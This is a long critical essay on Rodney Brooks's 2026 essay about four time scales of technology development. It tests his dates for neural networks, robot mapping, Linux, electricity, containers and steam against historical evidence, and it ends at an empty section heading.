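# Rodney Brooks's Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment

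## What Rodney Brooks's essay says

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* is an essay of about 1,300 words that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published on his own website on 1 August 2026. It discusses why people get the dates so badly wrong when they forecast technology. Brooks argues that four processes, each with its own speed, lie between a new idea and a changed economy, and that forecasters confuse them without noticing. Research takes ten to twenty years or more. Hype takes very little time. Bringing a finished product into mass use takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty. He argues mainly against the current expectations that large language models (LLMs, neural networks that learn to predict text, the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude) will soon replace office workers and that humanoid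 robots will soon replace manual workers.

Brooks has worked in artificial intelligence, the field he writes about, for fifty years. He became a graduate student in January 1976, earned a computer science doctorate at Stanford in 1981 and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. MIT CSAIL's biographical page, *Rodney Brooks*, lists the rest of his career. He directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and then its successor, CSAIL, between 1997 and 2007. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which ran from 2008 to 2018. He is now chief technology officer and co-founder of Robust.AI.

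Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots. Obvious' *Rodney Brooks*, a profile on a venture capital firm's site, describes them as collaborative machines for warehouses and manufacturing. Brooks is one of the harshest critics of humanoid robot makers, which compete with Robust.AI for many of the same customers and investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, quotes him calling the humanoid as all-purpose assistant "pure fantasy thinking" and predicting that the successful robots in fifteen years will have wheels. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he contrasted his company's robots, which have no remote operators, with the driverless taxis of Google's sister company Waymo, which do.

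His comparisons between kinds of robot deserve some skepticism for that reason. His general thesis deserves less, because slow adoption hurts any robot maker, including his own companies, and he was already arguing that adoption is slow in 2017, while he was chief technology officer of Rethink. If his career biases the thesis, his experience is the more likely source of bias. He has spent his career on machines that are expensive to build and slow to replace, and someone who had spent as long in web software might have reached different numbers.

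### The four scales

Brooks writes that, on the research scale, a new idea needs ten to twenty years before anyone understands it well enough to build a solid laboratory demonstration. Some ideas need much longer, because researchers make many false starts or because one hard step holds them up for decades. Once the laboratory technology is solid, there is often a "gold rush", in which major tweaks to essentially the same idea appear every six months or so. Outsiders probably see only this part of the research scale.

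Brooks's example is the neural network. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943. Of the models that followed, one that Brooks credits to Bernard Widrow had become dominant by 1960. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. Later researchers added convolution, which lets a network recognise an object anywhere in an image, and backpropagation, which adjusts the weights by tracing errors back through the layers. It took another twenty years for Geoffrey Hinton's many-layered ("deep") networks to overtake conventional programs at labelling images, in 2012, and a further decade for today's LLMs to appear.

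Brooks totals this at sixty years, evidently counting from 1960. Counted from 1943, it is nearer eighty, the figure he gives in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, a follow-up of 8 November 2026. Either total is far longer than the ten to twenty years it is meant to illustrate. Ten to twenty years fits much better as the length of a single step: seventeen years from McCulloch and Pitts to the threshold neuron, twenty years up to 2012, and ten more to LLMs. On that reading, a technology that needs several steps will take several such periods in a row, and nobody knows beforehand how many.

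Brooks gives no duration for the hype scale, but he illustrates its speed with the advertisements on San Francisco's buses. In mid-2025, he says, none of the buses advertised "AI agents", meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A year later, every bus had an AI advertisement and he could hardly find one about anything else. Hype spreads this fast partly because researchers and companies re-market their existing work under the new name and claim to have been doing it all along. Apparent activity can therefore jump before anyone has built anything new.

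Brooks says each wave of hype fades as the next one arrives. His examples are blockchain, the metaverse, IBM's Watson, molecular nanotechnology and expert systems, which were supposed to capture specialists' knowledge so that companies could lay the specialists off. *Hype is a Business Tool* (Jenson, 2025) gives a similar list, including quadraphonic stereo and 3D television, and calls the pattern by its usual name, the Gartner hype cycle. In that model, expectations surge, collapse and partly recover, whereas the pattern Brooks describes in 2026 mostly ends with the collapse.

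In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks described technologies that raise high hopes, disappoint, and then slowly gain people's confidence until they exceed those hopes, and he included blockchain among them. Nine years later he lists blockchain under "Pretty much gone now", without mentioning that he changed his mind. So even an experienced and sceptical observer can find it hard to tell a technology in a slump from one that is finished.

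The deployment scale covers the time from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks says this typically takes twenty years or more even for software, although extra copies cost nothing to make and need no supply chain where the computers already exist. He attributes the delay to customers. Some wait to see how the product works out for others, and some do not want to change the way they do business. A new program is rarely useful to a firm that will not reorganise its work around it.

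He illustrates this with Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Fifteen years later, companies were shipping commercial versions, but Microsoft Windows dominated. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. It now runs most back-end systems and billions of mobile devices. The twenty-year figure fits Linux best, with twenty-one years between first development and Microsoft's adoption, if that adoption is the right end point.

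Hardware takes longer still, though Brooks does not say how much longer. His example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk by Ernst Dickmanns that showed one driving on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007 the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles, made the idea look practical to a wider public. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and he took a Waymo taxi in San Francisco the night before he wrote the essay. The taxi ride ended somewhere other than his house, after more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support. Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in the city, which he calls tiny compared with the number of cars there.

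The anecdote is minor, but support staff are part of Brooks's explanation. In his view, supply chains, installation and customer support each take enormous effort, though people assume they will grow by themselves once the product works. He says making a product work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

On the economic scale, Brooks says a technology needs more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale before it reshapes the world's economy. His examples are domesticated animals and sailing ships from the ancient world, and domestic electrification, commercial air transport and container shipping from the twentieth century. This is the most consequential of his figures and the one he supports least. He gives no dates for any of the five examples, and to explain the figure he says little more than that the period is essentially a human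 lifetime and that the correlation is causal. He may mean that an economy changes only as the people who learned the old ways retire, but he doesn't say so.

The forecasting error is to treat these scales as one. As Brooks tells it, people hear of a research result and assume it will change everything. They take their dates from the hype, some of it spread by promoters who want to move capital markets, and expect a new world economy in one, two or ten years. The gold rush encourages this error because anyone who sees a technology improve every six months will be tempted to expect the same pace in hospitals and factories, where hardly anything changes so fast. A reader commenting under the essay inferred that announcements of new capability and complaints about reliability in the field can both be accurate, because they concern different scales.

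The argument depends on different things limiting each process (ideas in research, public attention in hype, habits and supply chains in deployment), not on the exact durations. If so, a laboratory breakthrough speeds up the later processes only if it also eases their limits. The natural objection is that AI might do this. Brooks dismisses that objection in a curt reply to another reader, who had suggested that the cycles are getting shorter.

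### Earlier versions of the argument

Brooks's essay on seven deadly sins, posted on 7 September 2017, describes seven habits of thought that lead people to mispredict AI. They include extrapolating exponential curves that are about to flatten and inferring broad competence from one impressive performance. The last is expecting new technology to be deployed too quickly. Brooks observed that Facebook was releasing new features almost hourly, because new code costs next to nothing to distribute and engineers can withdraw it if it fails. People in Silicon Valley had grown used to that pace and expected it everywhere.

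Brooks countered with examples of machines that stay in use for decades. Many cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040, which limits how soon all cars can be self-driving. The US Air Force was still flying a type of B-52 bomber introduced in 1961. Brooks had seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, released in 1990. Even new factories relied on programmable logic controllers, which date from 1968 and which technicians still program as if they were networks of electrical relays. One large manufacturer of this equipment told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He concluded that self-driving cars would take "decades, not years", and that real deployment might come four to six decades after the Munich drive of 1987, between 2027 and 2047.

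In the 2017 essay, Brooks treats web code as a fast exception that misleads people about everything else, while in the 2026 essay he says software too needs twenty years. The two claims are compatible, since sending a new version to existing users is a different job from persuading a business to adopt a product. But Brooks had to extend his argument to get from the first claim to the second. In *The Myth Buster*, a 2025 Newsweek interview carried on Robust.AI's site, he gave a purely digital example, the internet's move from its old addressing system, IPv4, to IPv6, which has room for more addresses. The move was planned to take two years, from 2001 to 2003, but Brooks said that in 2024 more than half of all traffic still used IPv4.

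In 2024, Brooks gave a more technical reason for delay in one of his laws of AI (reproduced in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). He argued that unless engineers carefully limit how they deploy an AI system, rare cases will keep turning up and will take decades to find and fix. This seems to explain the slow progress of driverless cars better than customers' reluctance does, yet the 2026 essay oddly leaves it out. By early 2025, he was applying his general view about delay to jobs, denying that the world was about to eliminate coding as an occupation or replace its drivers (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

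*Deployment at scale takes decades*, a post Brooks published in April 2025, argues for the claim in its title. Its evidence is a robot mapping technique that he helped invent in 1985 and that took some thirty years to become practical. Brooks concludes that research needs steady funding over long periods. He also offers a rule of thumb, which is to laugh at anyone who has a barely working demonstration, with doctoral students minding it behind the scenes, and says it will change the world in two years. The post did not yet separate the time scales of research and deployment. Under the scheme he adopted later, most of those thirty years count as research, because hundreds of people spent them making the method work at all.

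A month later, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he linked the hype in each field to errors from 2017. He thought the hype about humanoids came mainly from misplaced faith in exponentials and the speed of deployment, and the hype about generative AI mainly from confusing performance with competence and treating the technology as magic. In August 2026, he applied the criticism about speed of deployment to LLMs as well as humanoids.

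Brooks first set out the complete scheme in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the annual review of a set of dated forecasts that he began on 1 January 2018. In its introduction, he distinguishes the speeds of new research ideas, hype generation, large-scale deployment and fundamental change in the world's economy. He says that very different realities drive them and describes the mistake of jumping between them. The August essay adds durations and examples. In the scorecard, he says that his sense of the speeds came from watching AI and robotics professionally, for forty-two years by 2018. The durations are therefore an expert's estimates from memory, illustrated with a handful of cases, and he cites no dataset for any of them.

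### Dates for LLMs, and the terms he leaves open

Brooks gives no calendar years for LLMs in the essay, but some can be inferred from his figures. If LLMs became a product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, twenty years or more of deployment would put mass adoption in 2042 at the earliest. More than fifty years would put a reshaped economy after 2072.

The second date assumes that both periods started in 2022. Brooks does not say whether the scales overlap or add up. His phrase about fifty years of continuous deployment at scale could mean that the fifty years begin once a technology has reached scale. For LLMs, they would then begin in 2042, and the economy would change after 2092. His steam engine example in the November follow-up favours overlap, because research, deployment and economic change went on together for most of two centuries. He recounts that steam engines were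 pumping water out of coal mines at scale from 1712, fifty-seven years before the separate condenser made them much more efficient, and that further inventions kept opening new uses until the steam turbine of 1884.

It is also uncertain when deployment starts. Brooks counts from a "really solidly engineered" product, and he might well deny that ChatGPT was one in 2022. He forecasts, for the decade to 2036, that LLMs will need a great deal of surrounding mechanism to keep them boxed in, and he says that nobody has invented it yet for most applications. For those applications, the deployment period may not have started. That is a fair engineering judgement, but it carries a risk for the theory, because anyone who can change the start date afterwards can make nearly any duration fit.

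His examples are loose in the same way. The 1987 talk showed a research vehicle, decades away from a product, and work on Unix only began in 1969. Counting from those dates includes research time in the deployment scale and makes deployment look slower than it was. All the figures are also minimums ("or more", "over"), so only an early arrival can count against them, such as mass adoption of some software in well under twenty years or a reshaped economy in well under fifty.

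Testing whether a technology has arrived early requires more precise definitions than the essay gives. Brooks had defined a solid demonstration a few days earlier, in the July post, as one that works again and again. He never defines "at scale", though he treats 4,000 taxis in one city as far short of it. A commenter on the essay proposed distinguishing a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and rollout to other sites, because suppliers call all three "deployment". Only rollout is deployment at scale in Brooks's sense. He explains "reshape" only by example. The definitions below keep his durations and add the missing start and end points. For the economic scale, they use the overlapping reading, which gives the earlier date.

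| Scale | Clock starts | Clock stops | Brooks's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | First published version of the idea | A demonstration that works again and again | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | Only specialists know of the idea | The business press mentions it daily | Fast, no figure |
| Deployment | A solidly engineered product is on sale | Most of the people or firms it suits use it regularly | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
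| Economic | A solidly engineered product is on sale | Statistics for the whole economy, such as output per hour or employment by occupation, show a large change | Over 50 years |

Economists and historians who measure the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries call it diffusion. Deployment at scale is roughly the same process from the supplier's side. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or group, so it can be short even when diffusion afterwards is slow. Depth of use is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from how many have tried it. This distinction matters a good deal for LLMs, because a person who asks a chatbot one question a month and a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around one can both count as adopters.

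## The histories Brooks cites, checked

Brooks gets most of his dates right. He makes one clear mistake, about Microsoft Windows, and he dates steam power "at scale" to a year when there was only one working engine. A more serious problem is that almost all the durations he gives would change if he chose other reasonable start or end events, and he seldom explains his choices. He lists container shipping among the technologies that took over fifty years to reshape the economy, but it seems to have taken about half that.

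### Neural networks

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, set out to describe the nervous system in symbolic logic. Their neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active at the same moment, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. They proved that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, there is a network that computes it. But they assumed that the structure of the network never changes, so it could not learn. They knew that real brains learn, but argued that every network whose connections change has a fictitious equivalent with fixed connections.

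The threshold unit that Brooks dates to 1960 could learn. In June of that year, Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described a machine about the size of a lunch pail, which they called Adaline. An operator draws a crude letter on it with sixteen toggle switches, each of which supplies an input x of +1 or −1. With an adjustable weight a on each input and one more, a₀, to set the threshold, the circuit's weighted sum is

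s = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₆x₁₆

The output is +1 if s is above zero and −1 otherwise. A smaller unit could have two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and an a₀ of −1. Its s would be 1 when both inputs are +1 and negative otherwise, so it would output +1 only in the first case.

To train Adaline, the operator set a pattern, read from a meter how far s was from the desired answer, and turned each of seventeen knobs just far enough to remove a seventeenth of the error, then moved on to the next pattern. The machine usually settled after ten to twenty patterns, and it could tell apart about a dozen basic shapes.

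The date of 1960 is a judgement about when one design prevailed. In its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Nobel Committee for Physics finds a weighted sum already in the 1943 model, where one neuron can make several connections to another and so count for more. The committee also describes Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 proposal for a network with trainable weights. Of these two earlier dates, only 1943 would make much difference to Brooks's argument.

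The next step took much longer than its pioneers expected. A single threshold unit cannot compute "one or the other but not both". With two inputs, it would have to satisfy

a₀ + a₁ − a₂ > 0 and a₀ − a₁ + a₂ > 0,

which add up to a₀ > 0, and also

a₀ + a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0 and a₀ − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0,

which add up to a₀ ≤ 0. No weights can do both. Widrow and Hoff knew that their machine had limits of this kind. They wrote that networks of Adalines would overcome them and would be no harder to train than a single one.

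That was badly wrong, because a unit in the middle of a network has no correct answer to compare its output with, so the operator cannot read an error for it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised the limits of Rosenblatt's design in a 1969 book, and, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics, funding for the field then dried up for a time. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the hidden units, because it traces the final error back to every weight in the network. They had reinvented the scheme, and the committee cites forerunners from 1970 and 1982 that applied it to related problems.

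A step that looked easy in 1960 took twenty-six years, although part of the mathematics was available after ten. Brooks reduces this to "years more work", which is a pity, because it is probably his best evidence that nobody can tell beforehand which step will be slow.

Convolution came from a separate line of work. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had built a network that recognised patterns but failed when they were shifted or partly hidden. In 1979 he published the neocognitron, which copied the layered arrangement of "simple" and "complex" cells in the visual cortex. The Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima* (2021), a prize citation and biography, calls it the first deep convolutional neural network and says he trained it to read handwritten digits. It learned without backpropagation. Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980), the English version of the paper,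 describes its method as "learning without a teacher", meaning that nobody told the network the right answers. Yann LeCun and colleagues combined convolution with backpropagation in 1989, and by the mid-1990s several American banks used their networks to read the digits on cheques.

Brooks leaves out the cheque readers, though they partly support him. A bank that relies on a network to read cheques is well past the stage of a solid laboratory demonstration, and banks reached that point about sixteen years after Fukushima's paper, within Brooks's ten to twenty. The cheque readers also show that a technology can be ready for one task and still unable to do a similar one. Labelling ordinary photographs took until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories.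 Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

Their design was recognisably LeCun's, but much larger. They also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors of a kind made for video games, neither of which LeCun could have had in 1989. Minsky had run into the same obstacle decades earlier. In a 1981 interview that Liu (2024) reprints in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, he recalled deciding that large self-organising networks either were a bad idea or would need thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford to build. Brooks describes the research scale as the time that ideas need to form. For neural networks, much of that time seems to have been spent waiting for cheap computers and data.

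This would help to explain why the last step was so quick. Brooks dates the first appearance of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs), to June 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The transformer therefore went from publication to a mass-market product in under five and a half years, about half the minimum Brooks gives for reaching a solid demonstration.

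| Starting event | Years to the 2012 image result | Years to ChatGPT in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First computational neuron, 1943 | 69 | 79 |
| Adaline, 1960 | 52 | 62 |
| Neocognitron, 1979 | 33 | 43 |
| Backpropagation trains hidden units, 1986 | 26 | 36 |
| Deep network wins at ImageNet, 2012 | 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, 2017 | n/a | 5 |

Brooks can answer that the transformer was one of the tweaks that arrive every six months in a gold rush, and that the real idea was decades old. That is reasonable, since a transformer still consists largely of weighted sums and engineers still train it by backpropagation. But the classification changes the forecast. A forecaster in 2017 would have expected a solid demonstration between 2027 and 2037 if the transformer was a new idea, but results within a year or two if it was a tweak. Brooks's scale gives no way to classify a paper that has just come out.

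Brooks's figures of sixty years in August and eighty in November are easier to reconcile than they look, because in November he is counting the history of learning methods in general, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. McCulloch and Pitts's networks were fixed, so they don't belong in a history of learning, but two other starting points fit quite well. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections strengthen when two neurons fire together. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea of learning from reward on a computer to Alan Turing in 1948 and its first digital simulation to 1954. Both of Brooks's totals are sound for what they count, but neither can be used to predict how long the next idea will take.

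### Robot mapping

Brooks's other research case is the mapping technique he helped invent. When a robot tracks its position by measuring its own movements, its estimate becomes less accurate the longer it drives. If it recognises a place it has visited before, it can work out how far off it is and correct both its current and earlier position estimates. Roboticists call this loop closing, and it is the basis of simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while locating itself on it.

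As Brooks tells it, he and two friends in Toulouse, Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, presented the idea independently at the same conference in March 1985. Chatila and Laumond had sonar and some experiments, while Brooks proposed to use vision and had no experiments. Both approaches calculated the corrections poorly. In 1986 Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman published a better method, which Brooks says made the idea "practical-ish". Early this century, mapping more or less worked with laser rangefinders, but it didn't work with cameras until cheap graphics processors arrived.

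Product launches support his figure of thirty years for cameras. In 2015 iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba 980, its first vacuum cleaner to map a home with a camera. Mapping with lasers took less time. By 2010, twenty-five years after the conference, iRobot's competitor Neato was selling a vacuum cleaner that mapped rooms with a cheap spinning laser. Commercial warehouse robots were learning their maps through SLAM by 2020, according to *AMRs Way Back in 2020*, a post on Robust.AI's site.

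Brooks sounded more satisfied in the mid-2000s, when he said in Spinney's magazine piece *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that roboticists had become "pretty good at navigation" over the previous twenty years. Navigation is broader and vaguer than mapping with a camera, so he may not have changed his mind. Still, counting to that remark gives twenty years, and counting to the camera-guided Roomba gives thirty.

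SLAM is a better case for Brooks than neural networks in one respect, because he dates it from the first papers on a specific technique, which leaves little argument about when it began. It also supports the point about waiting for hardware. The graphics processors that made camera mapping cheap were developed for video games and then for deep learning, and robotics laboratories could not have produced them in 1995.

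### Unix and Linux

Brooks correctly dates the start of Unix to 1969, when Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began it at Bell Labs, and the start of Linux to 1991, when Linus Torvalds announced it. He is wrong that Windows dominated the market in 1984, the year he gives for commercial Unix. Microsoft released Windows 1.0 in November 1985, few people bought it, and Windows became a success only with version 3.0 in 1990. The dominant system on personal computers in 1984 was MS-DOS, also from Microsoft.

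Brooks's argument would hold if he had written "MS-DOS", since Unix did fail to dominate personal computers. The comparison is still a bit odd, because in 1984 Unix mostly ran on minicomputers and engineering workstations, which cost far more than PCs and did different work. Commercial Unix is also older than he suggests. A small company called Interactive Systems was selling a version in 1977. Microsoft announced its own, Xenix, in 1980, so Unix took only eleven years if adoption by Microsoft is what counts.

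Brooks does count Microsoft's adoption of Linux, and his date of 2012 is defensible. In June 2012 Microsoft announced that customers could run Linux on Azure, its cloud computing service, though its engineers had already contributed code to Linux in 2009. But Microsoft is a strange marker for mass use, because the company with the most to lose from a technology will usually adopt it very late, after most of its customers have. Microsoft sold the main competing product, and its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had called Linux a cancer in 2001.

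Earlier markers are easy to find. IBM announced at the end of 2000 that it would spend a billion dollars on Linux the following year. By the end of 2004, Linux ran more than half of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The first phone with Google's Linux-based system, Android, went on sale in 2008, and Android led smartphone sales within about three years. These markers came nine, thirteen, seventeen and twenty years after 1991. The deployment scale is also supposed to start with a solidly engineered product, and Torvalds did not release version 1.0 until March 1994. Linux reached the supercomputer majority ten years after that release, and even Microsoft's announcement came only eighteen years after it.

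Brooks could fairly reply that supercomputing centres employ experts who can fix their own operating system, unlike the ordinary businesses whose reluctance he is describing. In the mid-2000s a typical company was still buying servers that ran Windows or a commercial Unix, and Linux never became common on desktop computers. Linux therefore took about ten years to become common, took about twenty, or still hasn't done so, depending on which users are counted. Twenty years is a sensible middle figure for business use, but this one history isn't enough to show that software always takes at least that long.

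### Electricity

Domestic electrification can be dated from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York. The economic historian Paul David, who wrote the standard account of the delay that followed, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), estimated that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. The Census Bureau's historical statistics show that about a third of homes had electricity in 1920, about two-thirds in 1930 and over 90% in 1950, with farms well behind the cities for most of that time. Electricity took a little over forty years to reach half of American homes and almost seventy to reach nearly all of them.

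David was mainly interested in factories, because he wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some coal but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, buildings no longer had to be tall and strong enough to carry the shafts, and a mechanic could repair one line while the others kept running.

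That often meant a new building, and owners with a serviceable old one had good reason to wait. They also waited for cheaper power from central stations. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only in the early 1920s. David reported that annual growth in the efficiency of American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and that the spread of motors statistically accounted for roughly half of that increase.

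From 1882 to the 1920s is about forty years, so the case broadly supports Brooks, at least on the order of magnitude. It doesn't support his hint that human lifetimes set the pace, because David attributes the delay to how long factories lasted. That delay should be shorter where a technology can improve work in the buildings and on the machines that firms already own, although firms would still need time to find a better way to organise the work. David himself thought the analogy between electricity and computers had many limitations if taken literally.

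### Containers

In April 1956, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the first modern container voyage. A crane could move a sealed container between ship, train and truck, so dockers no longer had to carry its contents piece by piece. Regular international services began in 1966, as shipping companies were settling on standard sizes, and by the early 1980s most trading countries had a container port.

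Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller tried to measure the effect of containers on trade in *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade*, a 2013 working paper. Their method relied on countries having opened container facilities in different years. If containers mattered, trade between two countries should have grown unusually fast after both had adopted them, and most of all for goods that could be shipped in containers. They estimated that, among 22 industrial countries, containers raised trade between a pair of countries by 320% in the first five years and by 790% over twenty.

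The estimate may be too high. Governments probably built container ports where they already expected trade to grow, and tariffs were falling in the same decades, so some of the growth attributed to containers might have happened without them. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the effect would still be large. It also came early. The first international services were five years old in 1971 and twenty years old in 1986, so containers changed trade among rich countries some fifteen to thirty years after McLean's voyage.

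Brooks could get his fifty years by counting from 1956 to the mid-2000s. Manufacturing networks that run through Chinese ports developed mostly from the 1990s, and they arguably changed the world's economy more than anything containers did before 1986. But hardly anyone would say that containers were in use at scale in 1956. If the fifty years begin only once a technology is in use at scale, around 1970 for containers, the economy should not have changed before 2020. The histories of containers and electricity both count against that reading, so his figure can work only if deployment and economic change overlap.

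### Steam

Brooks gives his fullest economic history in the November essay, which has a slightly different theme, that things work until they don't, and don't work until they do. He argues that steam repeatedly transformed the world for about two hundred years, then stopped being the best answer to new problems around 1900. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam was never any use for aeroplanes or rockets. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may reach the same point after their present string of successes, though he says nobody knows when. Since replacements take decades to make practical, he wants researchers to start on them now.

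The essay adds to the four time scales, because a technology that reaches its limits early may never get its fifty years. But Brooks overstates his case when he writes that new technologies have eventually supplanted all past ones. A few paragraphs earlier, he points out that steam turbines still generate electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fission. He expects them to be used for fusion too, and he now thinks fusion will probably be practical in ten to twenty years. Around 2018, he joked that fusion had been forty years away for well over sixty years.

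Brooks's dates for Thomas Newcomen's mine pump, James Watt's separate condenser (patented in 1769) and Charles Parsons's turbine are all correct. But Newcomen had built only one such engine in 1712, and it took about two decades for the number to reach a hundred or so. Watt's condenser saved fuel, but turning factory wheels also required a mechanism for rotary motion, which he added only in the 1780s. Brooks says steamships carried cargo across oceans profitably from around 1838. Steamers did start regular Atlantic crossings that year, mainly for passengers and mail, but sailing ships kept most of the bulk cargo on long routes until more economical engines appeared in the 1860s.

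These corrections all lengthen steam's timeline, as does the best-known attempt to measure its effect on growth. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to the annual growth of output per worker in Britain. He added the growth in steam machinery per worker, weighted by the share of national income that went to its owners, to the improvement in the efficiency of steam power, weighted by its share of the economy. Before 1830 the total was 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year. It rose to about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850, largely because of railways, and to about 0.4 between 1850 and 1870.

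Crafts's method probably misses some indirect benefits, such as the freedom to build a mill away from a river, but they would have to be enormous to put steam's economic impact much earlier. Steam fits "over 50 years" at least as well as any other case Brooks mentions. It was a minor part of the British economy for a century after Newcomen's first engine, and it made its largest contribution about 140 years after that engine, or 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

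| Technology | First commercial use | Wide use | Clear economic effect | Years from first use to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1712 | Mid-19th century | 1830 to 1870 | About 120 to 160 |
| Electricity, United States | 1882 | 1920s | 1920s | About 40 |
| Containers, rich countries | 1956 | Around 1970 to the early 1980s | 1971 to 1986 | About 15 to 30 |

The times in the last column are shorter for newer technologies. When a reader suggested that the cycles were speeding up, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that people had made it in all his examples. But the dates for his own examples give the reader some support, as does Crafts's finding that computers and telecommunications had added more to American growth, and sooner, than steam ever did to Britain's. Still, three cases are weak evidence of a trend. Containers also changed one industry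 and the trade that depends on it, whereas steam and electricity reached almost every kind of work, so containers may have taken less time because they had less to change.

### Choosing cases after the outcome

Brooks chose his examples knowing how long they had taken, and he has been collecting slow ones for years. His earlier essay with the joke about fusion also cites gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected ninety-nine years later. These examples show that important things can take a very long time, but not how often they do, because Brooks would have had no reason to include an idea that worked within five years.

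Brooks's January 2026 scorecard includes two quick cases that the August essay doesn't mention. The first is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calculates this as growth of 38% a year for eight years, a very high rate for any complex technology, and admits that he did not expect it. The second is the German V-2 missile. Engineers developed it in the early 1940s and test-fired it more than a thousand times. Between September 1944 and the end of the war, the German military launched 3,172 of them at targets in five countries.

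Both rockets are hardware, which Brooks says takes longer than software. But they don't refute his explanation, because neither depended on persuading many hesitant customers. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of the launches, most of them for its Starlink satellites, and the V-2 had one customer, a government at war. If the slow part of deployment is persuading thousands of separate firms to change how they work, a technology that a single determined organisation both builds and uses should spread fast. Brooks's essay would have been stronger if he had included the two rockets and made this point.

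The smartphone is harder to fit to Brooks's time scales. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by 2013 more than half of American adults owned a smartphone of some make, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Millions of people had each decided to get a piece of hardware that needed factories, supply chains and customer support. Brooks might count from the clumsier smartphones of the 1990s, which would bring the total close to twenty years, but that would mean including products that most people didn't want.

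Age also distorts the sample. A list made in 2026 of technologies that took more than fifty years to reshape the economy can only include those in use before 1976. Any technology that came into use after 1976 and has already reshaped the economy did so faster than Brooks allows. The mobile phone and the World Wide Web are the obvious candidates. He could answer that they haven't changed the economy enough, or that the web is only a late stage of computer networking, which goes back to the 1960s. Either answer might be right, but both come after the fact, and a supporter of almost any duration could give similar ones.

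Brooks's selection of examples also leaves out evidence in his favour. All the technologies on his economic list eventually succeeded, but many more inventions fail. One example is the Hyperloop, a scheme for firing passenger capsules through near-vacuum tubes, whose companies Brooks says have all now closed. Someone who hears about a promising technology today can use the histories of successful ones to estimate how long it might take to succeed, but not how likely it is to do so.

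The histories explain delays well. They show factory owners waiting for old buildings to wear out, network researchers waiting for computers they could afford, and shipping companies waiting for an agreed container size. Someone who wants to know how long a new technology will take can ask whether it faces any of these obstacles. To estimate the typical number of years, a researcher would have to list the technologies before looking at their dates, include failures and quick successes, and use the same rule for every technology to decide when to start and stop counting.

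## Statistical studies of research lags, hype and adoption

### From discovery to use

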